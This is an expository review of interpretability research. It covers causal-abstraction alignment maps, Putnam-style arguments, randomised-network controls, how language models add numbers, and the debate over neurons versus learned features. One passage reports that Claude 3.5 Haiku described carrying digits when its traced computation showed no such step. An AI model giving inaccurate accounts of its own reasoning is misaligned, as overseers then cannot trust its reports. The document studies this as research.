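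Adolfi and colleagues found an easier problem, which is to find a circuit that reproduces the output for a single input and identify one neuron in it whose removal breaks it. The other neurons may be unnecessary. The team suggests that methods which delete one component at a time often solve this problem instead of the one researchers intend to solve. This would help explain why the resulting circuits contain unnecessary parts and change with the settings.

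Testing for redundancy is also feasible within a small, preselected group of neurons, by checking whether the output survives the removal of any few of them. The amount of work depends mainly on the size of the group. As with Yavuz's 12 neurons, though, the test can reveal only redundancy inside the group and would miss a rival pathway elsewhere in the network.

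## Untrained networks that seem to run an algorithm, and Putnam's rock

Méloux and colleagues could count the explanations of their XOR network because they limited the ways an algorithm could map onto it. Philosophers had already seen the problem with unlimited maps when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. By one standard, which allows any map, every object runs every program.

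### A rock that runs every automaton

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. He meant this as an objection to the view that having a mind consists in running the right program.

Take an automaton without inputs, such as a traffic-light controller that goes from green to amber, from amber to red, and from red back to green. Then watch a rock for six minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms keep moving and its surroundings keep changing. Call its states during the six minutes r₁ to r₆, and define the controller's states like this:

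- green = r₁ or r₄
- amber = r₂ or r₅
- red = r₃ or r₆

By these definitions the rock goes green, amber, red, green, amber, red, and every step follows the controller's rule. Nothing about the rock makes this grouping better than another. If we instead call the odd-numbered states "on" and the even-numbered states "off", the same rock is a switch that alternates between the two.

John Searle made a somewhat similar claim in 1992. According to the philosopher Shagrir, Searle argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

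### Chalmers's two requirements

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of what implementing a program involves. The rock lacks any connection to what would have happened with different input. When the parity program reads 1,0,1,1, its last step changes the tally from 0 to 1. If the last bit had been 0, the program would have left the tally at 0. Someone can pair four states of a rock with the four tallies from this run, but the pairing doesn't cover a different last bit. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objected to requiring such a connection, but he defended a weaker result than Putnam's: during a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run.

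Covering the cases that didn't occur is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which keeps moving to new states, and a dial, which stays where we set it. If we give each possible starting state of the traffic-light controller its own dial position, we can work out from the dial and the clock which state the controller should be in, whatever state it started from. For an automaton with inputs, a record of every input so far can replace the clock, as long as the object already gives the right outputs.

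Chalmers therefore also required each value in a program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object, and those parts to affect one another as the program specifies. The state of a real program is a list of many values. A wall is very unlikely to have thousands of parts that affect one another exactly as WordStar's variables do.

The swapping experiments on neural networks seem to test both requirements. A swap shows what would have happened if a variable had taken another value, and an alignment map gives each variable its own share of a layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard accordingly define implementation in terms of causal abstraction. But they let researchers first redescribe the network in new variables, so the definition can be very strict or very loose depending on which redescriptions are allowed.

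### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that with no restriction on the redescription, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or endless, as strings of text do.
2. Two different inputs never lead to the same hidden state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that makes the network give it.
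4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

To illustrate the proof with hierarchical equality, suppose the algorithm has one variable, B₁, which records whether the first two objects are the same. The alignment map rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, and the only restriction is that the map must be reversible.

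Different inputs have different hidden states, so the hidden state still determines the input. The map can give each input a code number and write it into every coordinate. For example, there might be two coordinates, the first standing for B₁ and the second spare. If AABB has the code 17 and ABCC has the code 42, the map gives (17, 17) for AABB and (42, 42) for ABCC.

Now we process AABB but take the first coordinate from ABCC, which gives (42, 17). No ordinary input produces two different codes, so we can choose which hidden state this pair stands for. The code 42 means that the first pair of objects differs, and 17 means that the second pair matches, so the algorithm would answer "no". We therefore choose an unused hidden state that makes the network answer "no". There is always one available, because if one state gives an answer, so do infinitely many states close to it. Once we have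 done this for every mixture of codes, every swap produces the answer the algorithm would give.

A list of inputs uses only a tiny part of the available numbers, so there are always enough codes and unused states. In a deeper algorithm, the spare unit carries the codes to the next layer. The network has to solve the task because the algorithm must also match the network when nobody makes a swap.

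The map does nearly all the computation in this construction. It looks up both inputs, runs the algorithm and selects a state with the right answer. The hidden state has much the same role as the record of inputs that lets an object be interpreted as running any automaton. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem as a stronger version of the arguments about rocks and walls, because the construction passes the causal tests that were supposed to block those arguments.

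The conditions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different hidden states if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also checked 1.28 million inputs in small networks trained on an equality task and found no two with the same hidden state. It is less certain that a language model can produce every word in its vocabulary, but earlier research suggests that words it cannot produce are rare in practice.

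The theorem does not imply that anyone could find such a map from examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting.

### A circuit that answers in one step

The map doesn't have to be enormous to cause trouble. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit, *M\**, that solves hierarchical equality for inputs of 0 and 1. It has two intermediate values, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, but nothing uses it. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂.

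*M\** has no unit for the standard algorithm's B₂, which records whether the second pair matches, but we can define B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal. We define B₁ as D₁.

| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ (the answer) | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different | Different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

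B₂ is correct in every row, and we can recover D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is 0. We then set B₁ to 0 and leave B₂ at 0. Only the last row has these values, and its D₂ is 1. The answer therefore changes to 1, as the two-step algorithm predicts.

In the original circuit, though, we have overwritten the answer, and changing D₁ alone would have had no effect. We have to rewire the circuit to make the change to B₁ hold for every input. For example, to keep B₁ at 1, we fix D₁ at 1 and make D₂ compare the last two inputs, which *M\** never compares separately. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept *M\** as an implementation in a minimal sense, because the new variables let us control it perfectly, but they doubt that the two-step algorithm explains how *M\** works.

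### Perfect scores without any training

Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps, starting with hierarchical equality and the same kind of small network used in the original alignment search. The simplest maps assigned variables to individual units, and others used rotations. The most flexible were reversible neural networks, which can mix the activations in complicated ways and then undo the mixing.

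In an untrained network, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with both relations, where guessing would give about 50%. The test swaps used new random objects, so the map had not just memorised the examples. A plausible explanation for the high score is that an untrained layer passes on a scrambled copy of the four objects, and a map that is itself a neural network can learn to compare the objects. As the equality network learned the task, simpler maps gradually came to score as high.

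The algorithm that stores the first object's identity was an exception. Its score stayed near 50% even in trained networks with flexible maps, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to only 1,000 examples, it got more than 99% of them right. With 1.28 million examples, it never exceeded 55%, even on its training examples. The map was probably too small to store all the necessary distinctions. Inputs with the same two relations also had hidden states very close together, which would make them harder to tell apart. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the maps in these experiments as strikingly hard to learn, but that mostly applies to this one algorithm.

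For a more realistic test, Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the ones about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

Untrained copies of all four models aligned perfectly with the algorithm, although none of them could do the task. Only the two larger models learned to do it. The two smaller models still aligned after full training, but less well than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, making the relevant information harder for the map to extract.

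The theorem doesn't cover these scores, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. The scores are possible because IIA counts only the model's answers after a swap, not the wrong answers it gives on its own. A swap usually creates a state that the model never reaches by itself, and a flexible map can be fitted so that this state leads to the right name.

The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000. The table shows when each kind of map could align the model with the algorithm.

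| Map | When it aligned the model |
|---|---|
| Reversible network with 8 layers | Almost perfectly throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network with 4 layers | Almost perfectly at most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network with 1 or 2 layers | Perfectly, but only later in training |
| Rotation | Almost perfectly, but only after full training |

The rotation's score rose as the model got better at the task, but the eight-layer map's score did not indicate how well the model could do it. Training seemed to rearrange the information so that a simpler map could use it.

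These results weren't completely reliable. Sutter and colleagues repeated the search on five other copies of the 410-million-parameter model. One copy never learned the task, and in another they couldn't find an alignment, perhaps because the search got stuck. A map often went thousands of training steps without improving and then suddenly succeeded.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response is to allow only rotations again. A rotation can't compute whether D₁ equals D₂ from their values, so this rule rejects the two-step description of *M\**.

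Sutter and colleagues report a useful test of this rule, because they knew which algorithm was right. The network receives three pairs of objects. It must answer "yes" if the first and second pairs both match, or if the second and third pairs both match. One algorithm has a variable for each of these two conditions. The other has one variable for whether the second pair matches and another for whether the first or third pair does. Both algorithms always give the same answers.

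They trained networks to keep the variables of one algorithm in particular units of the second layer, then tested both algorithms there.

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | IIA with a rotation: that algorithm | IIA with a rotation: the other one | IIA with a flexible map: either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable per condition | About 1.00 | About 0.75 | Nearly 1.00 |
| Second pair, and either of the others | About 1.00 | About 0.65 | 1.00 |

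Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while flexible maps could not distinguish the two algorithms. This is good evidence for preferring rotations, but the test was easy for them because training had put each variable into its own units, and a rotation can always find a variable stored that way. A network trained without this constraint may store its variables in ways that a rotation cannot find.

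Some networks do use other arrangements. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, these networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol and whose size encoded its position. Suppose the sizes shrink tenfold with each position. The sequence A, B, A then becomes 1 × A + 0.1 × B + 0.01 × A, or 1.01 × A + 0.1 × B. The first and third symbols lie along the same line, so no rotation can put them in separate coordinates. To read the sequence, one has to identify the largest term, subtract it and repeat with what remains. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss these variables, even though the network depends on them.

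A network's code for a variable can look non-linear because of how researchers define the variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, and found that non-linear probes read the colour of the disc on each square much better than linear ones. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) then used linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these worked well.

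The two descriptions contain the same information if we also know whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Getting from "mine" to "black" requires a test for equality, just as getting from D₁ and D₂ to B₂ does in *M\**. We can tell that the model's variable is "mine" and not "black" only if we restrict ourselves to linear maps, because both variables pass without that restriction. A failure to find a variable linearly may therefore mean that we looked for the wrong variable, although the onion code shows that this isn't always the reason.

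Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear code for a causal variable. Some variables take up more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, but a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains the circle. Most researchers assume that variables are encoded linearly and search only for those, which weakens the lack of counterexamples as evidence.

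Linear maps can also be too permissive. In the name-prediction task, Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that IIA with a rotation exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation may learn part of the task. Neuroscientists who match brain recordings to computer models similarly disagree about whether arbitrary linear maps are too permissive or unnecessarily restrictive.

### Keeping each concept in its own block

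Another option is to allow complicated changes as long as they don't mix different concepts. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked out which changes meet this condition. They assume we already have a correct causal abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, and ask whether each concept still has its own block after we redescribe the coordinates.

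They proved that two kinds of change always preserve this arrangement. We can transform the coordinates within a block in any reversible way, linear or not, and we can move coordinates to new positions if we keep track of which block they belong to. Any change that isn't a combination of these two breaks the arrangement for at least one abstraction.

They illustrate the problem with two bits, X₁ and X₂, each representing its own concept. The new coordinates are Y₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₂ and Y₂ = X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 now requires copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁, so the intervention no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value. Reading X₁ also requires both new coordinates.

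This is essentially the change of variables in *M\**, with "different" in place of "equal". If we start from D₁ and D₂ as separate blocks, the rule doesn't let us define B₂ by combining them. But if we start from B₁ and B₂, it equally rules out D₂. So we can use the theorem to avoid spoiling a good set of blocks, but not to determine which set is good in the first place.

The rule can also forbid harmless changes. Suppose a concept is X₁ ⊕ X₂ and we add a bit from another block to both X₁ and X₂. This mixes the blocks, but the extra bit cancels out and the concept stays the same. Zaghw and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can preserve a particular abstraction, though not every abstraction.

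They also ran a small experiment with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The inputs came from artificial data with two known concepts, and each autoencoder had two blocks of two coordinates. They edited a concept in one autoencoder and transferred the edit to others they had trained separately, using a linear map plus a constant for each block.

Four of the ten other autoencoders reconstructed their inputs well enough to be included. In those four, the transferred edits had an error of at most 1.2% of the data's variance, compared with about 0.8% for ordinary reconstruction. This supports editing whole blocks instead of single coordinates, since separately trained models can arrange the inside of a block differently. However, the autoencoders had the same structure as the process that generated the data, and Zaghw and colleagues used labelled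 examples to find the concepts.

### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

A map that only looks up inputs should fail on new ones. In the name-prediction experiment, Sutter and colleagues first tested the maps on new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the sentences used for fitting. They then repeated the experiment with separate sets of names for fitting and testing.

The untrained 410-million-parameter model no longer aligned with the algorithm, even under a flexible map. The trained model still aligned perfectly under a flexible map, and fairly well under a rotation. So the map for the untrained model had depended on the particular names, while the trained model seems to represent "the giver is the first person named" in the same way whoever the people are. The result also shows that we needn't reject a map just because it is flexible.

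A test on new inputs is much weaker when they resemble the inputs the map learned from. In hierarchical equality, all the test objects were new, yet the flexible map still scored over 80% on an untrained network. A map that has learned to compare vectors can easily handle new random vectors from the same range. *M\** has only 16 possible inputs, so there are no new ones to test it on.

Testing maps on new inputs doesn't always single out one algorithm, either. In the task with three pairs of objects, flexible maps for both algorithms scored nearly 100% on new inputs. The two algorithms give the same output for every input, so a new kind of input could distinguish them only if one map failed on it and the other did not.

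### Charging for complexity

Results from different stages of training suggest that researchers should report how complicated a map has to be. Needing an eight-layer map is a bad sign if a rotation works just as well in a fully trained model. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy should justify an extra layer, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

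Researchers who used probes had the same argument a few years earlier. A complicated probe can learn a task by itself, so its success may reveal little about the network. Some researchers checked whether a probe could also learn arbitrary labels. Others plotted a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measured how many bits it took to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say that nobody settled the argument.

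The task with three pairs shows why the exact penalty matters. In networks trained on the task without being told which algorithm to use, the algorithm with a variable for the second pair scored better when the map was a rotation. When the map was a small reversible network with one layer, the other algorithm scored almost perfectly. The algorithm that did better under rotations never reached a perfect score in the second layer, however wide the map was. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of network if one allowed only rotations and the other allowed a single flexible layer.

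Sutter and colleagues suggest, but haven't confirmed, that the networks may first have stored the variables linearly and later changed to a non-linear code. If so, a strict penalty on complexity would favour the wrong algorithm.

### Comparing with randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every method on a network that can't contain the mechanism in question. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for those that would appear to respond by chance.

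For a neural network, the obvious comparison is a copy with random weights. A researcher can make 20 such copies, fit a new alignment map to each, and see whether the trained network scores higher than all of them. If training made no difference, this would happen 1 time in 21, slightly less than 5% of the time. The maps must be fitted in the same way for every network. Reusing the trained network's map on the random copies would make the test too easy for the trained network to pass, because that map was never fitted to the copies.

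A high IIA should be compared with an untrained network's score as well as with guessing. An IIA of 80% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it is unimpressive if an untrained network also gets 80%. In the name-prediction task, a perfect score with an eight-layer map is no evidence of a learned algorithm when the names are familiar. The score is informative with new names, because the trained model still scored perfectly and the untrained one did not.

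*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing the trained model with a copy that has only some layers randomised, or one from partway through training, as well as with a fully random network. If a variable is just as easy to find after we randomise the layers above the word vectors, those layers probably didn't need to learn anything to produce it. A copy saved before the model could do the task can show whether the variable appeared along with the ability.

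We can't use any of these comparisons to choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained network. In the task with three pairs of objects, untrained networks often scored above 80% with flexible maps, and trained networks scored nearly 100% for both algorithms. Both algorithms therefore fit better after training, by about the same amount.

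## Addition in large language models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned tasks that researchers had designed, often to make a particular algorithm easy to recognise. Language models instead learn to add from ordinary text, where sums appear in tables, bills and dates. Nobody chose their method, and their training doesn't limit them to only one.

Three teams have tried to work out how large language models add small numbers. Two of them used openly available models that have a single token for each number up to a few hundred, so the models don't receive the digits of these numbers separately. Each number starts out as a learned vector, as it does in networks trained on modular addition.

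### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with between six and eight billion parameters. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for every number from 0 to 360. A Fourier transform showed waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the position along the direction of greatest variation also changed almost linearly with the number. They combined these findings into a formula that gives nine values for a number a: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included the period of 100 partly because we count in tens. A line and one circle together make a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

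A model could add numbers in this code by adding their angles, as the clock algorithm does. The table shows how this would work for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Numbers with that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

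The linear part of the code distinguishes 95 from 195.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing the vector for the first number in a sum with the one their formula gives for a different number, then measuring how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they swapped in the model's actual vector, so the formula's nine values reproduced about 86% of the effect. Nine principal components raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no meaningful effect, which shows that the formula can't fit arbitrary data. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the number vectors must also contain information the helix doesn't capture.

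Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn that into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

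Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. A model that looked up its answers in a table could also represent the sum as a helix, so finding that helix does not establish how the model computed the sum. They also accept that the MLPs might use something closer to the pizza algorithm. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama than in the other two models. They suspect that Llama uses additional methods because its MLPs are gated, meaning they multiply pairs of internal values together.

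GPT-J's mistakes give some independent support to the account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall mainly with a period of 10, so numbers ten away from the correct answer also score highly. Forgotten carries would also produce answers that are ten too low, but these answers were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

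They also asked why a model would use circles to represent numbers when it already has a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding positions along it. For answers up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. Despite the close fit, the line was too imprecise to reliably distinguish neighbouring numbers such as 95 and 96.

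### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion by studying individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 as the models did addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Nikankin and colleagues use 226 − 68 = 158 as their running example. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of the numbers in that range. Another kind of neuron is active when the first number is even. They call such rules heuristics. Each heuristic slightly raises the score of the right answer, and the researchers propose that this answer wins because its increases add up to the largest total.

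Nikankin and colleagues found the important neurons by swapping activations between problems. In Llama3-8B, a circuit consisting of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. A probe could read the answer at the last position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so they focused on the MLPs in those layers. In each of these layers, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) were enough. They defined several types of heuristic by looking at plots, then assigned a neuron to a type if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the type should cover. This classified 91% of the important neurons.

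Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that matched that type by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't match. Nikankin and colleagues also removed neurons from all the types that a particular problem matched, which lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number from other types. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

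These experiments show that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to. They are weaker evidence that the rules are a full description, because neither experiment replaces the neurons with idealised versions of their rules, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with their waves. Also, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 already depends on at least a rough value of the result, and its rule doesn't explain how the model computed that value.

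The heuristics account explains the model's errors least well. On average, problems the model got wrong matched more heuristics than problems it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected the wrong answers to come from matching too few. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly lower when the model answered incorrectly.

They also looked for an earlier method that the heuristics might have replaced during training. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually, without the sudden change seen in networks trained on modular addition. Even at the earliest stage when the model was good at arithmetic, removing them badly damaged its performance.

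### How an attribution graph is built

Researchers at Anthropic approached the problem with different parts. Many neurons in language models respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network to find better units, called features. They use them to draw an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how a model reached its next token on one prompt. The steps are:

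1. Train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. Training rewards accurate imitation with few active features.
2. Put the features in place of the MLPs to make a replacement model. For the chosen prompt, copy the attention patterns from the original model and keep them fixed. Then add error terms, which supply whatever part of the MLP outputs the features failed to reproduce. The replacement now gives exactly the original output.
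3. Calculate the links between features. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by a constant weight, and the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming links.
4. Remove the features and links with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.
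6. Change the features' activations in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 were active per token, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The error terms have no incoming links, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one test, the user asked for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model had refused. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it showed the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how the model identified that option as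 right.

The replacement may also reach the same output in a different way from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to many kinds of prompt and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

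### Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Addition was one of the successes. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, written _6 + _9, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The two paths meet at features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95. (There is also a path of intermediate precision.)

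This procedure doesn't need a separate carry, because the estimate only has to be within five of the answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is seven away. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is ten too low, so the two-path account would also predict errors like GPT-J's.

Features such as _6 + _9 act as entries in a lookup table for adding single digits. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs a step like this because an ordinary neuron or feature can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the operands. It adds a number that depends on the first operand to a number that depends on the second, then applies a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums have the same combined total before the threshold. An earlier layer therefore has to detect particular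 combinations of operands first.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual activation. Suppressing the features for an ending of 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for an ending of 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the low-precision features had the opposite effect on the two paths. Negative activations are unnatural, and the researchers usually chose the range of layers where a change had the most effect, so these results are better evidence that the paths are separate than they are for any exact value. Neither paper reports how much of Haiku's addition the two paths explain overall.

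Lindsey and colleagues got more convincing evidence from a swap in a different setting. They found that the _6 + _9 feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's publication year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the feature with the one for _9 + _9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, as the lookup table implies. The feature had the same function there even though nothing in the citation looks like a sum.

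Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of that procedure. A carry could be hidden in the error terms, but Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by arguing that the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do them through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate.

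### Waves that don't help

All three accounts require the model to identify a number's last digit. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined where this ability comes from in *Convergent Evolution* and found that waves in the number vectors are poor evidence for it.

Fu and colleagues found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every system they tested, including large transformers, recurrent models and simple word vectors from the 2010s. Even a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text had them. But in many of these systems, the waves did not make the last digit readable. The researchers trained models of about 300 million parameters on identical text and tested linear probes for the last digit, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had stronger period-10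 waves but scored no better than guessing.

A wave with a period of 10 appears when the average vectors for the ten possible last digits differ. For a linear probe to identify the last digit, those differences must also be large compared with the variation among numbers that share a last digit. Fu and colleagues proved that the waves are necessary for the probe to succeed but not sufficient. When they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number appeared overall, the waves remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

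Kantamneni and Tegmark also started from waves, but they then swapped vectors and measured the effect on the answer, so this criticism doesn't affect their main evidence. Fu and colleagues could also read the last digit almost perfectly in pretrained models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The information that the helix and two-path accounts require is therefore common in pretrained models, but its presence doesn't show how any of those models add.

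The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how it learns to add. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers were long enough to need several three-digit tokens, the models always learned vectors from which a probe could read the last digit. The final token of the answer is the sum modulo 1,000, so the model has to do modular arithmetic. When every number fitted into one token, the vectors depended on the training method and the random starting weights. When numbers were written in base 15, the remainders a probe could read were those after division by 3, 5 and 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and separately Nikankin and colleagues, also expect models that receive one digit per token to add differently.

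### Features or neurons

The studies of Llama and Claude divide the models into different parts. Ameisen and colleagues found their features substantially better than neurons by every measure they used, including how well a language model could interpret them. But learned features also have problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no feature promoting that word was active in all twelve, and larger transcoders produced even more specialised features. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models.

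In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. One famous example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another was a circuit in the same model that seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. Cammarata now considers both examples mistakes. In the second, no later part of the network uses the information about cars. After retraining the model with newer design features, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

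In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of them have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of concepts often responds to one concept that broadened during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

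Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single job. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports two critical reactions from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

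Cammarata and several colleagues published more systematic evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In one test on a Qwen model that activates only some of its parts for each token, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by only 2.9%.

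inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model can thus be sparser by percentage and still have far more active parts to explain. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of the technical work but points out that researchers wanted interpretability to anticipate new and unexpected behaviour, so the choice of test prompts matters.

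Even if the essay is right about superposition, neurons might not be the units a model computes with. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that concepts can lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons. The equality network was an example, since its variables could be found with a rotation but not by swapping single units.

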